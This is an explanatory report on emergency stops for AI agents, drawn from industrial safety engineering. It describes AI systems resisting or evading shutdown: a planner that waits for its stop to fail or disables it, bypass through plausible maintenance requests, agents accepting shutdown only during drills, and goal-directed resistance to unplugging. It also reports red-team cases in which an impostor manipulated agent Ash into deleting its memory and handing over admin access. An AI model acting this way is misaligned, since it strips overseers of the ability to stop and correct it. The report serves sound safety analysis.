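On an escalator, a needless stop might bruise someone, while a necessary one might save a life. If the needless stop would do a hundredth as much harm as the accident, it makes sense to press the button at a 1% chance of real danger. At a chemical plant where an abrupt shutdown could do half as much harm as the hazard, the threshold rises to one in three. A passer-by is unlikely to know whether the chance of danger is that high, which is a reason to leave the decision to trained operators.

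### Simple, sequenced, networked and agentic stops

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, which differ in who may order one and on what evidence.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who may order it | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds fixed in advance |
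| Networked | Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers assess it | Rules for each role, and a signal that reaches someone able to act |
| Agentic | AI agent with access to tools and accounts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the agent may distort |

At a chemical plant, the worker who first sees a danger may have no authority to shut anything down. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one.

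A passenger alarm doesn't always stop the train, because a train halted between stations is hard to leave safely and holds up the trains behind it. On modern British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to carry on to the next platform. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them that anyone had received it. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

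With AI, the parties may disagree about whether there is an emergency. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. Anthropic had the technical means to stop the service throughout, but the parties disputed who could order a stop and how much evidence they needed.

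### What stops harmful AI systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a classification scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each applied the scheme to the remaining 1,400 without access to the other's answers.

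The models first judged whether the AI system was central to the harm, and 1,213 incidents met that test. For each one, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez applied preset rules where the models disagreed, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after it had finished doing the harm did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident still counts as one with no stop.

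Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops. Regulators or other officials ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in another 34 cases. Technical cut-offs built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the fewest stops, at 32.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, as at Davis station, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classed legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 cases and technology as missing in 126. Technology was more often what was missing in cases of physical harm (51 of 64) and cases involving agentic systems (30 of 35).

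The figure for agentic systems is weak evidence about software agents like the one migrating the shop's database, because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. Perez found only two incidents in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

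The 80% figure applies to reported harms, so it can't serve as a failure rate for AI stops in general. The database probably misses many successes, because a stop that works before anyone gets hurt seldom makes the news.

Coding by language models adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

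*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The first value implies a chance agreement of about 63%, which is high because most incidents fell into the "no stop" category. The models can also agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five.

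The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less secure. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and the result was strongly affected by a single coding rule, under which deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms counted as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks platforms lack a reliable way to screen out such content would count many of those cases as missing technology instead. The finding that reported harms usually ran their course without a stop doesn't depend on this rule.

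### Stops that nobody should have triggered

Pranksters can misuse a stop button that anyone can press. Washington's transit authority used to avoid drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because an abrupt halt can throw riders off balance. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing got caught in an escalator and strangled them. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of the emergency alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. The usual remedy is to fine the culprit afterwards, which is tolerable when a false stop does little damage.

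A false stop can do more damage to an AI agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents in a laboratory. Each agent was a language model connected to email, a chat service and its own computer. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another participant, who had no authority over Ash, changed their display name to "Chris" and began giving Ash orders.

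In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent ID with the earlier messages and refused. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and went along with a request to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. The deletion is better documented than the shutdown, which Shapira and colleagues list as carried out in their summary of the case, although their screenshot caption describes only preparations for it.

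Ash didn't resist being shut down, so it would have done well on a test of whether an agent accepts shutdown, but it had no reliable way to tell who was asking. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would partly solve the problem on that chat service. This fix would be harder to apply to an agent that works across several services, because some may not offer a stable ID to check.

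An agent can also trigger a false stop. Another participant persuaded Ash to keep a link to rules that the participant could edit. The participant then added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to do so.

In a third case, a researcher whose name Ash had published without permission used the grievance to demand larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and refused to deal with other users. Chris reversed this with one message. Ash also couldn't reliably stay silent. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to block incoming messages.

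Stricter identity checks would have kept out the impostor, but they can also keep out someone with a good reason to stop the system. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while a child without an account is home alone. An ordinary switch on the oven would solve that problem, because anyone could use it and it could only turn the oven off. Ash's chat channel carried requests to shut down, delete files and change the administrator, and a display name was enough to authorize any of them. A designer could let anyone affected by an agent pause it, but require stronger proof of identity before it deletes anything, accepts a new administrator or restarts. Strangers could still pause the agent for no good reason, so the designer would have to make sure it could stop at any point without leaving behind something like the midnight deletion job.

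## How the reliability of a stop is calculated

A stop can fail even when the right person triggers it in time, because one of its parts may have broken months earlier without anyone noticing. Engineers can't rule this out, so they estimate how likely it is and compare the result with the limit set in the risk assessment.

### Faults that stay hidden

Take a chemical reactor with a pressure sensor that closes the feed valve if the pressure climbs too high. A valve jammed by corrosion is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will jam, but maintenance records from thousands of valves give an average rate. Setting the sensor to trip at 12 bar on a vessel that bursts at 10 is a systematic failure. The trip will fail every time, even with a new sensor at the same setting.

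Many random failures only interrupt production. If the valve's signal wire breaks, for example, a spring closes the valve and the reaction stops. A jammed valve is worse because it can't close. If the equipment's own diagnostics detect the jam, staff can repair the valve or shut the reactor down. Otherwise the jam can go unnoticed, because a valve that has stood open all year looks the same whether or not it can still move. Engineers call a jam that nothing reveals a dangerous undetected failure.

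The usual remedy is a proof test, a periodic check for such failures. A technician might apply a false high pressure to the sensor, see whether the valve closes, and repair whatever doesn't work.

### The chance that a stop is dead when needed

IEC 61508 grades a rarely used safety function by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when something calls for it. "Rarely used" means at most one demand a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the four bands:

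| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a function needed more often, such as a press's light curtain, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

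Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and *T* the number of hours between proof tests. At *t* hours after a test, the chance that the function is already dead is about *λt*. That chance climbs steadily from zero to *λT* just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ *λT* / 2

The approximation works as long as *λT* is small. Suppose the reactor's trip has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years, and a technician tests it every year (8,760 hours). Its average probability of failing on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The failure rate has to cover everything the trip needs to work, including the sensor, the controller and the valve.

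The result depends on maintenance as much as on the equipment. If the plant tested the trip only every three years, the average would rise to 0.013, which is SIL 1. If the plant tested yearly but the test missed a tenth of the faults, and these stayed hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average would nearly double to 0.0083.

### Two channels and the failures they share

The plant can make the stop more reliable by adding a second sensor, controller and valve, so that either channel can cut off the feed alone. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is about (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3 between tests. With the same parts and the same yearly test, the average is about 0.000026, low enough for SIL 4.

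The channels are rarely that independent. A flood could short out both controllers, or a technician who misread the manual could set both sensors wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event that disables several supposedly independent protections. IEC (2010) devotes an annex of IEC 61508-6 to estimating the effect of such events on hardware. A common approach is to assume that a fraction *β* of dangerous failures disables both channels at once:

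PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² / 3 + *βλT* / 2

If *β* is 5%, the first term is about 0.000023 and the second about 0.000219. The total is about 0.00024, which is in the SIL 3 range, and about 90% of it comes from common-cause failures.

A third channel of the same kind would barely help if a common cause disabled all three as often as it disables two, because the total would still be about 0.00022. Cutting *β* to 1% would lower the two-channel figure to about 0.00007. To reduce *β*, engineers run cables by separate routes and buy the two channels from different makers. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes in the third edition of IEC 61508-2, the part on hardware.

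### A demand that waits for a fault

All these averages also assume that demands are equally likely whether or not the stop is working. This is usually reasonable for a reactor, since a pressure surge is no more likely while the valve is stuck. The assumption may not hold for a system that can detect the fault. The following calculation illustrates the difference and does not come from IEC 61508 or any published assessment.

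If the warehouse robot has a single stop channel with the same failure rate and yearly test, and someone needs to stop the robot once in ten years, at a random moment, the chance that the channel is not working is still 0.0044, or about 1 in 230.

Now suppose the planner can tell when the channel is dead, perhaps because the motors still draw current after a routine stop. It puts off anything that would make a worker press the button until then. What matters now is whether the channel fails at any time in those ten years, or 87,600 hours:

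1 − e<sup>−*λ* × 87,600</sup> = 1 − e<sup>−0.0876</sup> ≈ 0.084

The planner has an 8.4% chance of finding at least one period when the button does nothing. That is 19 times the chance that a random demand on identical hardware would fall in such a period.

More frequent testing would help less than the standard formula suggests. Monthly tests would cut the chance of failure on a random demand to about 0.0004, which is SIL 3, but would not change the 8.4% chance that the stop is dead at some point in the ten years. Tests shorten dead periods but don't prevent them, so they help only if the planner needs more time than a dead period lasts. A second channel with 5% common-cause failures helps more. It reduces the chance that the whole stop is dead at some point in the ten years to about 0.5%, which is still about 20 times the two-channel system's chance of failure on a random demand.

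If the planner can disable the channel itself, the hardware figure no longer bounds the risk. Let *q* be the chance that the hardware has failed when someone presses the button, and *d* the chance that the planner has disabled a channel that would otherwise have worked. The stop then fails with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

If the hardware fails with probability *q* = 0.0044 and the planner disables the stop with probability *d* = 0.1, the stop fails with probability of about 0.104. Perfect hardware would only reduce this to 0.1, and a second channel does not help if the planner can reach both. Records of worn relays can't be used to estimate *d*, which depends on what the planner can reach and whether it has any reason to interfere.

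Deliberate interference with a stop has so far meant people bypassing or attacking it. IEC 61508 addresses this mainly by referring engineers to security standards. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft of the third edition's general part, requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but it does not cover the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from impairing the safety function.

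### Software has no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out. A program does the same thing every time it runs with the same inputs in the same state, so a fault in it has usually been there since someone wrote it. IEC 61508 therefore treats software failures as systematic and doesn't give them a rate. The figure of 0.0044 covers only hardware, even if a program triggers the trip.

Developers must use more demanding methods as the required level rises. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the draft of the software part, grades these methods by systematic capability, which is a measure of confidence that systematic failures won't prevent the function from working. The methods include tracing each safety requirement through the design to a test, and running tests that exercise every branch of the code.

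The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence in a narrow role, fault correction. It advises against this use at SIL 2 and above, according to Braband and Schäbe (2020) in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, and neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1, according to Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) in *AI at work*. The entry is about software that repairs a control system while it runs, which Braband and Schäbe say would make the system unpredictable. A camera system that has learned to spot people near a robot would do a different job, since the learned behaviour would be the safety function itself.

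Such a camera system would probably use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set automatically by training on examples. ISO and IEC examined the difficulties this raises in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

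One difficulty is that a neural network's training examples take the place of a specification. An engineer can require a car to detect every pedestrian but can't list every way a pedestrian might look. If the examples include too few people in wheelchairs, the network may miss them, and the omission won't show up in any line of code.

A network is also harder to test than ordinary safety software, where developers can usually check the protection against each hazard separately. Examples added to fix one problem may change how the network handles another. Running every branch of the code reveals little, because the same arithmetic runs whatever the network has learned. Performance can also decline in service when conditions differ from those in training, for instance after a change of season or sensor.

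The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, calls the mismatch with conventional methods a gap that developers will have to fill with other safety arguments. Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose one such argument, which treats an AI system's mistakes as random failures and counts them toward the same failure limit as hardware faults.

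Their example is a system that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If one group has mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, and the cut-off *z* lies above the mean, the chance of putting an object from that group on the wrong side is

1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With the cut-off three standard deviations away, the error is about 0.0013. If that error meant missing a person in danger, adding it to the reactor's hardware figure would give about 0.0057, still within SIL 2.

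Braband and Schäbe call this an academic example because it assumes that the designer knows the true distribution. For real systems, they consider relying on a record of safe operation, but this would require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate 300 million hours.

Their proposal also has a problem that more data may not solve. Most trained networks always give the same answer to the same input, so the apparent randomness comes from which inputs they receive. An error rate measured in testing applies only if the inputs in service resemble those in the test, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text acknowledges. An agent that chooses where to go and what to do also affects which inputs it receives.

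### The standards for AI components

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well safety engineers can assess it. Existing standards are enough for class I, which could include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has checked. Class II needs additional methods. No known set of methods reduces the risk of class III technology enough. Deep neural networks usually fall into class II or III.

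The technical report also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety. At level A, the AI is part of the system that performs the safety function. At level B, developers use it only to build that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, separation prevents it from having any effect. At level D, engineers can use existing standards for any class, including class III, so much depends on how well they separate the AI from the stop.

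The warehouse planner would probably not qualify for level D. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives, as one example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often people or equipment place demands on a safety system. The planner does this whenever it chooses a busy aisle over an empty one. If the planner is also in class III, TR 5469 has no accepted way to assess it. However, the example covers only the number of demands, not whether they occur while the stop isn't working.

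A technical report sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, which is a technical specification and can set them. They registered its first part as a project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, describes this part as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

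The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along, and IEC closed voting on its general part on 13 November 2026. Under the draft scope that BSI published, the standard applies directly to class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II. The draft also lets engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a class III network, although the rating would apply only to the computer.

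Some industries have their own documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers cars. A draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, the European standard for railway software, would add guidance on machine learning. The draft went out for comment in April 2026.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Two neural networks trained on similar data may both miss the same person in a wheelchair, so the second may add little protection. The same problem could affect alignment techniques. Many AI developers say they rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one layer can fail without causing a disaster.

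Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far those layers might fail together. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than one technique if they always failed together. By the engineers' formula, even if only 5% of each technique's failures had a cause that disabled all ten, they would fail together about once in 200 cases.

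Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the safer method.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, a system starts to feign agreement with human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine oversight.
- **Spillover:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
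- **Evaluation:** checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system that behaved well in alignment training behaves dangerously in new situations.

They judged the techniques as follows:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, spillover, evaluation, generalisation |
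| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, spillover, evaluation, generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
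| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the combined work | Cost, generalisation |

Dung and Mai left three combinations undecided: debate with cost, and Scientist AI with capability and collusion.

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five weaknesses, so even in combination they could all fail for the same reason. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because Dung and Mai mark only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, for both. That weakness is also the most widely shared, affecting every technique except Scientist AI.

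These are judgements based on the literature, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. The table records whether a condition might defeat a technique, not how often it would, so two techniques could share all their weaknesses and still seldom fail on the same occasion. Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, although their discussion warns that it may be prone to both. The table should not be used to derive anything like *β*, but it does give a reason to doubt calculations that multiply the failure probabilities together.

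None of the seven techniques is a stop. Dung and Mai focused on ways to train or design safe systems, and set aside methods for limiting the harm from unsafe ones. They also left the study of agents designed not to resist shutdown for later work. The deception they describe still matters for testing a stop. A proof test can find a jammed valve because the valve stays jammed during the test. But a system that accepted shutdown only when it recognised a drill would pass every proof test, so testing it more often would not make it more likely to stop in a real emergency.

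## People who bypass or attack machine stops

Machine safety faces intelligent opponents. Most are workers who find a safeguard in their way, and a few are attackers who want to cause damage. A worker who has disabled a safeguard can often put it back before an inspector arrives, so factory inspectors have long dealt with something similar to an AI system that behaves well only during a drill.

### Operators who defeat interlocks

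An interlock prevents a machine's dangerous parts from running unless a guard is closed. Opening the door of an interlocked lathe, for example, stops the spindle. To run the spindle with the door open, an operator has to make the interlock's switch register the door as closed.

In 2003 Germany's accident insurers for industry set out to learn how often people tamper with machine safeguards. Their inspectors kept hearing of serious accidents on machines with disabled safeguards, but the accident statistics did not record tampering. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the two surveys that followed, both centred on metalworking firms.

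*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a general survey in which 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or workplace-safety specialists, estimated how common bypassing was. On average, they put the share of protective devices that were bypassed at just under 37%, with 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are expert impressions, not counts. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of a little under a third.

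For the second survey, inspectors recorded 202 actual cases, with the operator's help where possible. The sample probably overrepresents bypasses that are easy to see, but it provides more information about motives. On average, a bypass took about 12 minutes, and three-quarters needed no specially made or purchased tool. Most of the machines were less than ten years old. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the firm how to do it.

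Operators mostly wanted to get on with their work. When the inspectors asked what the bypass was for, 23% of operators said it made the work faster, and others said they wanted to see what the tool was doing. In more than 9% of cases, the job could not be done without the bypass. Only 3% of operators saw tampering as a sporting challenge. Firms tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of cases, and 14% of operators said their employer expected it.

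The operators also thought the bypass was fairly safe. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while the inspectors rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute both the habit and the misjudgement to reinforcement, in which behaviour becomes more frequent when it is rewarded. A bypass saves time every day and rarely leads to an injury or a reprimand, so after many uneventful shifts the operator concludes that it never will.

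A newer survey found that bypassing was still common. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from DGUV, the insurers' present umbrella organisation, reports the answers of 839 people surveyed between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that firms ran 27.2% of machines with a safeguard defeated at least some of the time, and 39.6% in wood and metalworking. This does not show that bypassing has increased since 2006, because the old survey counted devices and the new one counts machines. A machine with five guards is counted if even one of them is defeated. Most respondents (57.3%) believed the practice had declined over the previous decade.

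Respondents named clearing faults as the most common occasion for bypassing (63.3%), followed by setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). Where managers tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report that bypassing had caused an accident. Some of that difference may reflect who answered, since people who know a workshop well will hear about both the bypasses and the accidents.

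### Removing the reason to bypass

If operators bypass a guard because they can't do their job with it closed, a stronger lock solves only part of the problem. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) recalls at least two occasions of reviewing machinery that had been made unusable by its protective devices. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory studied computer-controlled machine tools for two years and identified poor design as a major reason operators defeat interlocks, according to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*.

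ISO 14119, the ISO standard for interlocks, was last revised in 2024. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Its examples of these objects include screws, coins, adhesive tape, string and spare parts for the switch itself. A chapter on design starts with minimising the motivation to defeat the interlock, then covers additional measures that make defeat harder.

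The lathe's designer would check whether the operator can do every necessary task, including setup and clearing jams, with the protection working. If not, the machine may need a window in the right place, or a mode in which the spindle turns slowly with the door open while the operator holds down a switch. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, likewise traces much of the bypassing to machines that offer no safe way to do such jobs.

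A rough calculation shows why the standard covers opportunity as well. Suppose the interlock delays an operator by 30 seconds each time the door opens, and the door opens 40 times a shift. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up saves 20 minutes a shift, so the operator recovers the setup time in the first shift. If a better design cuts the delay to 5 seconds, the bypass saves only 3 minutes 20 seconds a shift, and recovering the setup time takes until the fourth shift. Many operators would no longer bother, but some might. The designer can discourage them by placing the switch out of reach or by using a coded switch, which responds only to its matching part. ISO calls the coding high-level when there are more than 1,000 variants.

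The warehouse planner is in a similar position to the lathe operator, since every stop delays its orders. The German surveys suggest that an obstructed task and an easy way round the obstruction are enough to lead to interference, even without hostility towards the safeguard or the people it protects.

This remedy works less well for AI shutdown. A machine designer can often let the operator finish the job with the guard working, because the guard isn't meant to prevent the job, but shutdown is meant to prevent it, at least for a while, so no improved mode can remove the conflict entirely. Faster restarts and fewer needless stops would reduce the AI planner's incentive to interfere, just as a shorter delay reduces the operator's. But a person ignores small gains, out of laziness or because they don't want to risk injury or losing their job. An agent that maximises expected utility acts on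 any advantage, however small, so its designer has to reduce the advantage of interfering to zero or below.

### The attack on a refinery's safety controllers

Process plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves whose only purpose is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia and infected its controllers with malware that researchers named Triton.

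In 2022 the United States unsealed charges against a programmer at a research institute of Russia's defence ministry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that the conspirators designed the Triton software to stop a refinery's safety system from working, so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the software twice caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the refinery down.

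Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that an attacker's software failed an internal check in a refinery's controllers, and the system went to its safe state. The fail-safe design worked against an attacker as it would have against a broken wire. The refinery lost production but was not physically damaged. If the software had passed the check, the plant could have kept running with no working automatic shutdown.

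The people who looked after the safety system did not recognise the first failure as an attack, and the company called in security specialists only after further failures. Jeffries and colleagues also fault the refinery for poorly separating its safety network from its other networks and for leaving the controllers open to reprogramming. They recommend keeping some protection that software can't reach, such as pressure relief valves and safety circuits built from relays.

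The attackers were also learning from the shutdowns, which a mechanical fault such as a corroded valve can't do. Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that several weeks after the second shutdown, the accused programmer allegedly returned to the company's network and searched its files for information on how the refinery had responded.

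### Safety standards that refer to security standards

The year before the attack, IEC had added two security requirements to IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants. Cusimano and Gale (2018) describe them in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. The plant must carry out a security risk assessment to find the safety system's vulnerabilities, and the design must be resilient against the risks identified. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* attributes the change to a wider threat. The first edition had mainly considered physical threats from inside the company, whereas an attack over a network can come from anywhere.

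The more general standards leave most of the detail to security specialists. The coming edition of IEC 61508 refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for industrial security and to a technical report, TR 63069, on coordinating safety with security. For machinery, IEC (2021) covers security in a separate report, TR 63074.

Safety and security engineers need to coordinate because their priorities can conflict. A security engineer wants to install a software update as soon as someone finds a weakness, while a safety engineer wants to leave a tested controller alone until they have shown that the update doesn't impair the trip. Security engineers also can't calculate a figure like the 0.0044 for the reactor's trip, because attackers choose when and how to attack.

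### Volkswagen's engineers and Volkswagen's cars

Engineers have methods for dealing with motive, access and tampering. In all of them, the intent belongs to people who act on the equipment, such as a lathe or a refinery, from outside. ISO's definition of "defeat" describes someone acting by hand or with an object, and the security standards describe an intruder.

Perez illustrates the distinction with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully only when it recognised test conditions, so the cars passed in the laboratory and polluted on the road. Their behaviour resembled that of an agent that accepts shutdown only during drills, but managers and engineers, not the cars, had devised the scheme. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and US courts sent two employees to prison. Once investigators had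 found the code, engineers could replace it without worrying that the cars would find another way to cheat.

Perez argues that the law on stopping dangerous things has always relied on a difference between people, who may evade a rule strategically, and machines, which stay inert. An AI agent can break this pattern by working against its own stop and by corrupting the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it. Corrupted evidence is not new, since the indictment describes Triton as designed to make an unsafe plant look normal. But that deception did not come from the refinery's operators or its process. If an agent learned in training to behave well only when tested, there might be no author to prosecute or line of code to delete.

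### When the controlled system can learn

Physical protection carries over best from accidents to deliberate attacks because it works the same way whatever causes the danger. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whether the cause is a fault, an intruder or the plant's own control software. For the same reason, a stop for an AI agent is better if the agent has no means of altering it.

It is hard to know what the planner could use to bypass a stop. ISO can list coins and string as readily available objects because designers know what is lying around a workshop. For the planner, such objects include its messaging account and the maintenance request form. It could ask a technician to disconnect a robot's stop button, claiming a sensor fault. Many firms already tolerate bypassing, so a plausible work order might meet little resistance. The planner could do this without touching the switch,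 and a designer who had checked only its network permissions would miss the route.

Some barriers also rely on the limits of human patience. A thousand possible codes are a serious obstacle to someone trying spare parts one at a time. A program that could make a hundred attempts a second could try all thousand codes on a software lock in ten seconds, unless the lock limited the attempts.

Deterrence is the measure that transfers least well from human operators to an AI planner. Two-thirds of respondents to the newer German survey named a clear commitment by management as an effective measure, and almost half wanted tougher action against offenders. Both work on people who can lose their jobs, and an operator who reaches past a guard also risks injuring a hand. The planner faces neither risk. Its developers can penalise interference during training, but only when they detect it.

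Detection itself gets harder when the opponent can practise. The refinery's controllers faced two known attempts, and each one stopped the plant and gave people a chance to investigate. An agent in training may make thousands of attempts at a task, with little consequence for any single failure. If a check catches 99% of attempts to get round a stop, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is

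1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

If training rewards the agent for completing the task, it strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, including a successful bypass. The lathe operator acquires the habit in much the same way. An inspector can detect a tampered switch by comparing the lathe with its drawings, but the agent's tendency to bypass would be spread across the numbers that determine all its other behaviour, with no original drawing to compare them with. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some checks out of training, so that the agent gets no practice at bypassing them.

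## Why a goal-directed agent may interfere with its stop

An agent might interfere with its stop even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Having a goal may be enough, because most goals are easier to achieve while the agent is running. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to use some of the same means.

### A chess robot and a cup of coffee

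The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) responds to roboticists who reassure nervous people that they can always unplug the machine. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises its expected wins has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It even has a reason to murder the person trying to unplug it, because its goal counts only chess and gives no weight to human life.

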